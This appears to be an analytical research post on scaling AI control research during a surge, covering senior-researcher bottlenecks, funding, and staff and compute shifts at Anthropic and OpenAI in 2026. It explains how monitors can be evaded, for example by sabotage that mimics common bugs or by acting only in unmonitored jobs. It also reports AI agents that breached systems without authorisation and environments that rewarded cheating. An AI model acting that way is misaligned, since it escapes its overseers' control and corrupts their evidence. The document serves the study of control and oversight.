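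The shortage of political will might also ease in a crisis. Topaz and colleagues described the field in April 2026, when companies and governments were leaving good ideas unused. A surge would probably begin because one of them had decided to act, perhaps after catching a model in serious misconduct. But it would still need people to organise the work, especially if many new staff arrived at once.

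A company could not easily solve the problem by spending the surge on generalists either. According to Topaz and colleagues, experienced professionals from outside the field can handle finance, law and personnel without knowing much about AI safety. But organisations struggle to find programme managers, who need to understand the research well enough to judge which projects matter. Topaz and colleagues say motivated junior people can learn this work fairly quickly, but their own residency would train at most 30 in its first three months.

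## How far the work depends on a few senior researchers

In the invented programme of 50 test settings, a hundred builders had to wait for decisions from two senior researchers. Those decisions took 150 working days, compared with about 2,000 for building. They were only about 7% of the labour, but they determined how long the whole programme took. Whether real control projects are like this depends on which decisions newcomers can't make, how long those decisions take, and how many people can make them.

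### The decisions that need experience

A company that lets a model work inside its network might worry that the model will delete data, steal secrets or distort the results of safety experiments. It won't have time to test for everything, so someone has to choose which threats to test. A small bias in the safety experiments could mislead the company for months, whereas it would probably notice a missing database within hours and restore it from a backup. But newcomers may well choose to test for deletion, because a program can check whether a file still exists.

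Someone also has to judge whether a setting is a fair test. Almost any monitor will catch simulated sabotage that requires the model to open a file no ordinary task touches, so even a poor protocol will get an excellent score. If the sabotage instead looks exactly like a common programming mistake, no monitor can catch it, and a good protocol will look useless. Both settings run without errors and produce clear scores, so an engineer who knows only the software could easily miss the problem.

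It is also hard to know when the red team has tried hard enough. If the red team finds no successful attack in two weeks, either the protocol is strong or the team has run out of ideas, and the record of failed attempts can look much the same in both cases.

Someone also has to decide which uses of the model a test result justifies. Suppose a protocol stops 98% of attacks in tests on software repair. That might justify letting the model repair the company's internal tools, where a missed attack would do limited damage, but it would not justify letting the model edit the code that trains its successor. Whoever decides has to know the weak points of the test and the company's plans for the model, and few people know both.

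An inexperienced engineer's mistake in building an environment usually shows up as soon as someone runs the test. A mistake in one of these four decisions can stay hidden, because the evaluation still runs and gives a score. Managers therefore can't simply let newcomers make these decisions and correct any mistakes afterwards.

### What scarce senior time does to a schedule

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the relevant argument in 1967, about machines with many processors. Let *s* be the share of a project's time that goes on steps which extra staff can't shorten, and let *k* be the factor by which the staff grows. Then

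speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

This is the earlier formula for a project's length, using shares of the total instead of months. The speed-up never exceeds 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes.

| Serial share of the project | Speed-up with 10 times the staff | Speed-up with 100 times the staff | Ceiling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

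Growing the team tenfold is reasonably worthwhile if the serial share is 5%, but at 40% the project goes only about twice as fast, and each person achieves on average less than a quarter of what a member of the original team did.

Nobody has measured *s* for control research, so any claim about whether the field could make good use of ten times the staff depends on a guess about which row of the table applies. A control team could get a rough figure with little effort by recording the days on which work stopped because someone was waiting for a senior researcher's decision.

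Four senior researchers could make twice as many decisions as two, so senior decisions are not strictly serial. They act like serial work in a surge because the number of people who can make them hardly changes within a few months. Amdahl's formula also assumes that deciding and building never overlap. They did overlap in the invented programme, so the formula is somewhat too pessimistic for it. A company might also prefer to test more settings in the same time rather than the same settings sooner, and the limit would then apply to the number of settings. Two senior researchers with 20 days a month between them, spending three days on each setting, can handle fewer than seven settings a month, however many builders there are.

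Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described a different cost in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone on a project of *n* people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are

n(n − 1)/2

links to maintain. Ten people have 45 links and 50 people have 1,225, so five times the staff brings 27 times the coordination.

Most organisations limit how many pairs of people have to coordinate by dividing staff into teams. Fifty people in ten teams of five have ten pairs inside each team and another 45 among the ten team leaders, or 145 in all. But this works only if the leaders can settle most matters themselves. A control programme with two people able to judge a test setting can't fill ten team leader posts, and its teams would keep sending their questions to those two.

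Brooks's rule is that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the existing staff have to stop and train the newcomers. If each newcomer to a control team needed half a day a week of a senior researcher's time for the first three months, a senior researcher training ten of them would have no time for anything else. A surge would then slow the research down before speeding it up, and a short one might end before the newcomers had done enough work to make up for the time spent training them.

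### What employers report about supervision

The best evidence that this happens in AI safety comes from MATS, which runs research fellowships for people entering the field. In the fourth quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included AI companies, non-profits, commercial safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work.

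The interviewees described a field with many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Even with money available, each senior researcher could take on only a few juniors before supervision got worse. Organisations therefore hired mainly people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues because a hiring mistake would take up time they couldn't spare. The skill interviewees found most important and hardest to teach was "research taste", which covers choosing promising directions, setting a project's scope and deciding what to do first, and these are similar to the decisions a control programme depends on.

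Some of the larger organisations had enough supervisors to take on more people but were limited by internal rules on headcount. A surge would help them immediately, because managers can change those rules quickly.

MATS calls the study a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative one. It gives no figure for how many juniors a senior researcher can supervise, the number most needed to estimate how many juniors the field can absorb. It also doesn't separate control from other safety research, and newcomers to control may need less supervision because many of their tasks are clearly specified. MATS has an interest in the subject, since it trains researchers and the same post includes a request for donations. But the finding that employers struggle to absorb junior researchers is probably not self-serving, because an organisation that trains them gains little by reporting it.

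The shortage may also have changed over time. An earlier MATS study, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), drew on 31 interviews and found that the large AI companies wanted experienced experimenters to clear a backlog of experiments. A surge would do the most good in this situation, where a company has more ideas than people to carry them out. In the later interviews, organisations still preferred people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the daily experimental work.

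Meanwhile, the supply of juniors has grown fast. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of the field's published writing on hiring, gives the same estimate as Topaz and colleagues: 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026. Topaz commented on a draft, so the two estimates are probably not independent. That is about three times the 750 technical safety staff in the count behind the eight-to-one proposal. If 150 of those 750 were senior enough to supervise, and each could take four juniors, the field would have 600 supervised places, many of them already filled.

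Fellowships are nevertheless very hard to get into. The review puts many programmes' acceptance rates below 3%, and Pivotal, which runs a fellowship, gives about 3% for its own and 1% to 5% for similar ones. Yet many programmes accept fewer people than they have room for.

The MATS interviews suggest one explanation. If mentors can only work with people who need little guidance, applicants who need a lot would not benefit from a place on a programme. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests another explanation, that selection is poor. Even good assessment methods predict candidates' later performance only moderately well, and staff with thousands of applications to read can't spend long on each. If mentoring is the limit, more places would achieve little without more mentors. If selection is the problem, many capable people are already available, and a surge could begin by going back to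 the rejected applications.

The data can't settle which is right. The figures on acceptance rates and empty places both come from research that the review's author had not yet published, and the author had been involved with AI safety for four months at the time. The review also relies heavily on MATS for its account of the mentor shortage, so it adds little independent support to the interviews.

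Programmes have tried to save mentors' time by hiring research managers, who follow a project's progress and help with planning but don't have to be outstanding researchers. According to MATS's job advertisement *Senior Research Manager*, a person in that post starts with a team of three or four research managers, which supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows. This is a promising model for a surge in control research because it would free senior researchers from routine supervision, though they would still have to judge the threats and the results. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research managers are particularly hard to find.

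MATS has also moved to three fellowships a year to increase its capacity (MATS, 2026). Its mentors for the ten-week autumn programme work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, among other places. Those organisations would need the same people to direct a surge in control research.

### How quickly funders have placed their money

A funder that suddenly has money for a large grant call also depends on a few experts to decide what is worth doing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, opened such a call, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025. The project covers control as well as alignment. *Announcing the Alignment Project* (UK AISI, 2025) put the fund at over £15 million.

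UK AISI's *How to apply* set a quick timetable. Researchers had until 10 September to submit a first proposal and would hear a week later whether they were shortlisted. Those shortlisted would then spend four weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned to help them, and would get a decision between 5 and 19 November. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, by which time new partners had raised the fund to £27 million.

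The UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), three months after the planned date for decisions and almost seven months after the launch. The institute doesn't explain the gap, and applicants may have heard earlier. But the plan to sort the first 800 proposals in a week looks optimistic. The money also reaches most projects slowly, because the institute pays monthly in arrears as researchers meet their milestones.

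In February the institute promised that applications for another round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later announced that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. *The Alignment Project* gives no reason, so the change is not evidence that the institute had run out of reviewers or good proposals.

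Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given much larger sums. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. Applicants first submitted a 300-word summary, and the funder aimed to reply within about two weeks. One grant under this call, recorded by Good Ventures, gave Redwood Research $1.1 million to work with outside researchers.

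Jake Mendel, who joined the technical team in late 2024, reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, when it had three grant investigators. Its staff had also roughly tripled, and he thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. The team's grantmaking therefore seems to have grown in step with the number of people it had who could judge research, and it had trouble finding more of them. When Mendel got his offer, no other candidate was still being considered, and a year later he doubted that the team would find enough suitable people for the three or four posts it wanted to fill.

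By May 2026 the shortage was affecting what Coefficient Giving could offer. It had closed a call for proposals so that its staff could look for founders of new projects instead, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by one of its employees. The post claimed that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant leaving millions of dollars unspent for another year.

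Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The funder shortened its investigations and cut the number of approvals each grant needs, so a typical grant now requires the agreement of the main investigator and one other person. It approved one initial grant of $10 million 12 days after the first conversation.

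Those 12 days and the seven months of the Alignment Project are hard to compare because the funders faced different decisions. The $10 million went to help a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, set up an institute. A funder can act fast when it backs somebody whose ability other experts have already established. The British institute had to compare 800 proposals from 466 institutions, many of them probably from people its reviewers had never met. Most people who joined control research in a surge would be more like the British institute's applicants.

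Large grants also leave recipients with the difficult work of turning the money into research. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Redwood still has to decide whom to hire and what they should work on, and its senior researchers have to supervise them. Some of the money may go on computing power and higher salaries, which Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for. The funder argues for funding organisations early partly because they need time to expand, hire and plan. Its figures show that money for control can arrive within weeks, but not how soon the research follows.

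Money is becoming less scarce across the field. In the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), the figures for eleven funders add up to about $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected in 2026. These funders have about 110 staff between them. The compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses, and some money is counted twice. Applications are plentiful, but funders say that few fit what they want. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, written for Coefficient Giving, lukeprog (2025) said that most useful activities had no significant project behind them because of this shortage of suitable applications.

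### Whether written rules can replace some of the judgement

Senior researchers could write down some of what they know. They could agree on a standard list of threats, build a few shared test settings, and publish the criteria they use to judge results. If a setting is well made, many projects could reuse a decision that was made carefully once.

The gain from written rules could be large. In the earlier example of a project with a serial share of 20%, ten times the staff gives a speed-up of 3.6, and no amount of hiring can take it past 5. If written rules halved the serial share to 10%, ten times the staff would give a speed-up of 5.3, more than unlimited hiring could achieve at 20%.

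However, rules tend to settle the easy cases. Suppose 40 decisions take a senior researcher one day each and another ten take three days each, or 70 days in total. Rules that settled all 40 easy ones would remove 80% of the decisions but only 57% of the work.

The four decisions also differ in how easily they can be reduced to rules. Deciding whether a setting is fair is perhaps the easiest to turn into a checklist, because an engineer can confirm that the harm is possible, that honest work sometimes touches the same files, and that a careful reader could in principle tell sabotage from a mistake. A list of threats is useful until models gain an ability its writers didn't foresee. A company can require a minimum number of red-team hours, but hours don't measure the team's skill. Deciding what a result justifies is the hardest to standardise, because it depends on how a particular company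 plans to use a particular model.

If 50 teams build their settings from the same flawed template, all 50 results will share the flaw, and their agreement will make it harder to notice. Teams that each designed their own setting would make more mistakes in total but would be less likely to make the same one. A senior researcher should therefore spend longer on a template than on a single setting, which somewhat reduces the time that templates save.

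For the Alignment Project, a large programme, UK AISI announced in advance that proposals had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and that teams had to be capable of carrying them out. Applicants therefore knew what to aim for, but somebody who knew the field still had to judge whether an idea was innovative. The institute gave each shortlisted team a research sponsor and had a separate panel assess the full proposals.

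Employers in the MATS interviews wanted something similar for hiring, a standard form on which mentors would rate each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. They had little use for ordinary academic references because, one said, every professor calls their students brilliant. The form would be valuable only if the mentor had supervised enough people to know what the ratings meant. It would let more employers use a senior person's judgement, but someone senior would still have to assess each fellow.

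A more sceptical view is that organisations demand more experience than the work requires. One commenter on the grantmaker post cited the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings in people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. If those temporary staff do it well, the commenter argued, the job can't be so hard that funders must wait for specialists before making grants, and if they do it badly, the fund is doing harm. The post's author replied that the fund mostly responds to applications, whereas Coefficient Giving increasingly has to work out what is missing and find someone to build it.

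Similarly, a recent recruit to control research might be able to approve another setting of a familiar kind but not to choose a new kind. Managers could use a surge better if they separated these two jobs and kept their most experienced people for choosing new kinds of setting.

### How long new senior researchers take to form

Grantmakers disagree about how much experience their job needs. The commenter recalled that a former grantmaker had asked for people with six or more years of work experience. The post's author disagreed, naming four colleagues who had joined during or soon after their studies and had directed large sums and shaped strategy within 18 months. But the author added that Coefficient Giving could hire only so many such people before it needed more experienced managers.

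Redwood Research published its first control paper in December 2023, so by October 2026 few people could have had much more than three years' experience in control research. Its senior researchers became senior quickly or brought their judgement from other kinds of research, and both are mildly encouraging for growth. Experienced people from security or machine learning might learn to make some of the four decisions within a year, though nobody has followed a group of them to find out.

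A short course is unlikely to be enough to train a senior researcher. Some employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship often ended before they could tell an independent researcher from one who did well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates, though the trials would produce less research. Both formats might help an organisation find people with good judgement, but they leave little time to develop it. AI companies also need engineers who can build safeguards into their products without making the products worse, and MATS reports that this skill usually takes years of work in industry.

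If each of ten senior researchers could train two juniors to senior level in 18 months, there would be 30 senior researchers at the end of that time and 90 after three years, provided that everyone stayed and the new seniors trained others at the same rate. A six-month surge would end a year before the first juniors were ready.

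## What happened when AI companies moved engineers to safety and security in 2026

A company that can't wait for junior researchers to become senior can reassign existing staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, which is the closest thing so far to a real surge. They moved large groups at short notice, mostly into security, and have published far more about the work than about its effect on risk.

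### Safety staff before the moves

In March 2026, Mint carried a Bloomberg column that estimated how many people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to give figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to work them out from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. Glass.ai identified 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, including 119 at Anthropic. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in February, according to Olson (2026), so its share would be about 6%.

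OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic argued that all its key teams did some safety work, and that the count left out many people whose main job was reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't reply.

The count could be too low, because public profiles often don't reveal what somebody works on. It could also be too high, because Glass.ai included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounty schemes, which pay for reports of security faults. Glass.ai defined safety broadly, from alignment and security to preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health, so possibly very few of the 373 worked on control. The person who made the eight-to-one proposal estimated that the field's established organisations had about 40 full-time control staff.

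Even if the true figure were three times as high, only about a tenth of the four companies' employees would have worked on safety. A company with so few safety staff can double their number by moving a small part of its workforce.

### Anthropic's reassignments

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its models had become worth stealing and its staff were using far more autonomous AI agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more people than Glass.ai had counted in Anthropic's whole safety staff. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security from pretraining (the long initial stage of a model's training) or reinforcement learning (a later stage in which the model learns from rewards).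 Product teams stopped developing most new features.

The transfers were temporary. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could go back to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

Anthropic described all this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Most of the engineers were probably back in their old jobs by the time of that disclosure, which suggests that the transfers were not a response to those incidents.

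Anthropic moved more staff to safety and security in the autumn. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had taken first steps towards the safety rules he wanted legislators to adopt. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical team leaders.

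Adding these figures to the 150 would give a misleading total. Most of the spring group had finished before the autumn group began, and a researcher who left pretraining in April might also be counted among the "dozens".

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He would postpone the training again if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Small-scale research and development continued in the meantime, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期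 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026).

If 150 people worked throughout the six-week delay, they would supply about 200 person-months of labour, twice what the hypothetical programme of 50 test settings needed for building. But the programme's two senior researchers could make the decisions for only about nine settings in that time. The delay also has to be weighed against the speed of Anthropic's other work. METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

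Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. But it notes that on 26 October Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. This makes the delay fairly credible.

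The staff figures come from Anthropic itself. Independent evaluators now work inside the company and might be able to check the figures, although thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

### OpenAI's reassignment

The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. According to one unnamed person in a Reuters story, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure. The story, which The Indian Express published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, doesn't give the total number of production engineers, so it's unclear how many were reassigned.

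In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave an interview that is consistent with this account but does not confirm it. Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026) reports that he said the company had slowed several runs and made very painful adjustments to many of its processes. Both changes came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. In November, OpenAI announced that it was preparing its next "security sprint", a short period of concentrated work, with researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral Systems.

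OpenAI may have lost some of the experience that new safety staff would need. The *Financial Times* reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company also dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn. It accused them of breaking its rules on confidential information, while they said they had put safety ahead of its short-term interests (The Insider, *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*). OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. Whoever is right, a company that loses experienced safety researchers will find it harder to direct the many engineers it moves into safety.

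### Which control work is ordinary engineering

Security engineers already know how to build much of a control protocol. For example, a company can't monitor an AI system that it doesn't know is running, so it needs an inventory of every running job, including who started it and what it can access. Suppose a company has 5,000 jobs running, its inventory lists 4,900, and its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions in the listed jobs. The monitor catches about 93% of all harmful actions if they are spread evenly across the jobs, but none if a misaligned model chooses to act only in the 100 unlisted ones. Engineers can find those 100 jobs without a theory of scheming, though the work is tedious.

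Most of the changes Anthropic listed from its spring effort are of this kind. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. It also recorded more of what happens on its machines, so staff could see unexpected behaviour as it occurred. These measures hinder both human thieves and misaligned models.

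An alarm also has to reach somebody with the authority to act on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all security alerts before human analysts see them, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. OpenAI has also introduced a system that can automatically stop a model's activity if staff don't resolve an alert in time, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

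The engineering is seldom quite enough, because most of these tasks include at least one decision about how a misaligned model might behave.

| Part of the protocol | What a security engineer can do | What needs control expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of running jobs | Find every job and record its owner and permissions | Very little |
| Access limits | Remove permissions and block network traffic | Deciding which remaining permissions a model could misuse |
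| Logging | Store records where the model can't change them | Deciding which actions might reveal sabotage |
| Incident response | Send alarms to someone who can stop the job | Telling an accident from a deliberate attack |
| Safety case | Collect evidence that each safeguard works as described | Judging whether the evidence justifies the planned use |

Access limits can't solve the whole problem, because a useful model must be able to affect something. A model with no internet connection can still put a subtle fault into code that the company's staff later run. The company needs a control evaluation to find out whether reviewers would catch that fault.

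Anthropic also tried to divide a large amount of checking among many people. By the spring, it was producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks its models train on, faster than it could check them. Some rewarded a model for cheating. Automated checks could flag suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each one, and faults appeared faster than staff could remove or repair them.

In April, the company began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments in use. It wrote a common specification, asked owners to test and repair their own environments, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. This was alignment work, but a programme with hundreds of control settings could use the same method, with a small group writing the specification and owners making the repairs in parallel.

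Anthropic's results also support the earlier worry that mistakes of judgement can stay hidden. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Doubling the number of reviewers would not solve this problem if the new ones were no better at recognising a real fault.

### Safety cases and the need for permanent staff

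Engineers on loan can repair a network and then return to their products, but safety cases create new work with every model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by the company's own employees, and another before outsiders can use it. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

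In a hypothetical example, a company that takes six models a year through three reviews each would need 18 safety cases. If each case took two person-months of engineering to gather the evidence and eight days of a senior researcher's time to examine it, the company would need 36 person-months of engineering and 144 days of senior time a year. Three engineers could gather the evidence, but examining it would take about two-thirds of one senior researcher's working year. A second, independent review of each case would raise the senior time to 288 days, more than one person can work in a year.

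Fixed deadlines can turn this steady demand into repeated small surges. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make future models more capable. According to Mynavi News, this gives human researchers time to study the model. If a thorough study takes 300 person-days, Anthropic would need 30 people free for the ten working days in that period. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, and over 60 days the same study would need only about seven people. A longer wait could help a company short of experienced staff more than a larger team would, especially if the study includes steps that must be done in order.

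The law he proposes would add to the demand in other ways. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out their own tests and audits. Those organisations would probably try to recruit from the same small group of experienced researchers. Anthropic writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it already expects many of its safety goals to need large efforts across several departments.

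### People moved, faults fixed and risk reduced

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed a good deal about what the reassigned engineers produced, such as the faults they fixed, but neither company has published a measurement of how much the reassignments reduced the risk of serious harm.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | About 150 product engineers in spring; dozens of technical staff and more than 100 others in autumn | A quarter of production engineers, according to one unnamed person |
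| Outputs | More than 18,000 security issues fixed; tighter access to model weights; restricted computing clusters | Training systems without internet access; monitoring of most uses of its frontier models |
| Outcomes | No published measurement of the change in risk | No published measurement of the change in risk |

Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei as writing that this was typical of what companies were finding with the help of AI. Because AI helped, the total doesn't show how much the reassigned engineers contributed. It also counts a trivial fault the same as one that would let an intruder copy the model weights. Nobody knows how many faults remain, so the 18,000 could be most of them or only a small share.

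Still, extra engineers are probably useful for making repairs, because AI systems have made faults much easier to find. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also identified 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open-source projects and had confirmation that 629 of them, about 12%, had been fixed. Anthropic doesn't run those projects and some repairs may have gone unreported, so the comparison with its internal systems is loose. But the figures suggest that finding a fault can be much quicker than getting it repaired.

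The little evidence about outcomes is mixed. Anthropic acknowledged that its spring effort had not covered the tests that it and other organisations ran on its models, especially those run by others. The incidents it disclosed in July happened in that kind of test. The teams that met their exit criteria may have done everything the company asked, but the criteria didn't cover the tests where the next failure occurred.

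In late October, Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached internal discussions of sensitive details about Anthropic's models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. The break-in shows that most teams could meet their exit criteria and a capable outsider could still get in. The spring effort may still have helped, because without it the intruders might have got further.

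Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal tests for cases where a model had broken out of its isolated environment. It found none among the tests that used its own isolation software, although models had exploited some errors staff made in setting up the environments. This search comes closer to measuring outcomes than a count of repairs does, but it covers only behaviour that the automated search could recognise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan in September that the AI companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

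A company could learn more by giving an outside team the same time and access before and after a surge and comparing the team's progress each time. OpenAI's sprints with outside researchers could become such a test if the company repeated them under similar conditions and published the results.

### How much of the labour reached control research

Probably only a small part of this work contributed to control research. The spring group at Anthropic went to security, reliability and privacy. Some of the security work strengthened the safeguards that a control protocol relies on, but keeping a service running or protecting customers' data usually has little to do with misaligned models. OpenAI's engineers worked on security infrastructure. The autumn group at Anthropic is more promising for control research because some of its engineers went to monitoring and alignment, and many had trained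 models themselves. They would know what ordinary work inside the company looks like, which helps in building a realistic test.

Anthropic hasn't said how many people moved to each area. Suppose 150 people moved in the autumn and were split equally among alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, which would put about 37 in monitoring. If a third of those tested monitors against a red team while the rest installed and maintained them, control research would gain about 12 people, a 30% increase on the 40 full-time staff in the earlier count. If all 37 did control research, the field would nearly double. The uncertainty about how companies divide their staff is therefore large compared with the size of the field.

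The moves give better evidence about how fast a company can begin a surge. A company's own employees already have security clearance, know the software and have managers who can reassign them in a day. Several hundred outsiders would have none of these advantages. The senior team leaders who moved in the autumn could also take over much of the organising. They would need time mainly to learn how to judge threats and test results.

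Some of the engineering may help control research even if the engineers never design a control evaluation. Until the monitors, inventory and logs work, researchers have to test a simplified copy of the company's protocol, and the score may depend on safeguards that the company hasn't installed.

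## What additional computing power can and cannot buy

A company can reassign computing power even faster than it can reassign engineers, because chips need no retraining. In control work, the company can use it to run monitors on its models every day, repeat tests of a control protocol, or train the models that researchers need for experiments. More chips help with all of these, but only until the work also needs more people.

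### The cost of running monitors

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring requires compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though the share varies a good deal with the kind of work. At that rate, if a model's work takes 100 hours of chip time, checking it takes about 20 more.

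This figure is a share of the computing power used by the work being monitored. *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, presents it in the headline as a share of the company's resources, but the text explains that OpenAI did not mean a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers. The total computing power needed depends on how much work the monitors cover. Monitoring work that uses 10% of a company's computing power takes another 2%, and monitoring work that uses half takes another 10%.

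OpenAI first required the monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, a stronger model then unreleased, might have reached the company's "critical" level of risk for cyberattacks, and it later extended the rule to everything Astra did with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most of their uses inside and outside the company, so the 20% overhead, if it still holds, applies to much more work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for this overhead. The company therefore has to buy extra chips or take them from other work.

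The computing power needed for monitoring probably varies partly because OpenAI checks in stages. Lightweight detectors examine everything a model does and pass anything suspicious to automated reviewers, which need far more computing power. In an invented example, the detectors use 2% as much computing power as the work they check, and a full review uses three times as much as the work under review. If the detectors pass on 6% of the work, the total overhead is 2% + 3 × 6% = 20%. If they pass on 12%, it is 38%. A company that buys more chips can therefore set its detectors to flag more of the work.

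More alarms also require more staff. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to establish that one of the most serious alarms is false, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't. A company with 1,000 alarms a day, each taking one person 15 minutes, would need about 31 people working eight hours a day. Doubling the monitoring would probably about double the number of alarms, so the company would need about 62 people.

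Daily monitoring also lets researchers count how often a monitor raises a false alarm on ordinary work, which is hard to measure in an artificial setting. They learn much less about how often it misses sabotage, because nobody knows how much there was to catch. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that on 20 September OpenAI's agents again reached computers they were not meant to access, and that the company says its systems flagged this 15 minutes after it started. That is fairly quick, but one caught case is no evidence of how many others went unnoticed.

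### How much computing power OpenAI moved to safety

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. According to a *Media Monitor* summary of a 30 September interview in *MIT Technology Review*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training new models to safety work, "especially monitoring". A second *Media Monitor* (2026) summary has "including monitoring" instead.

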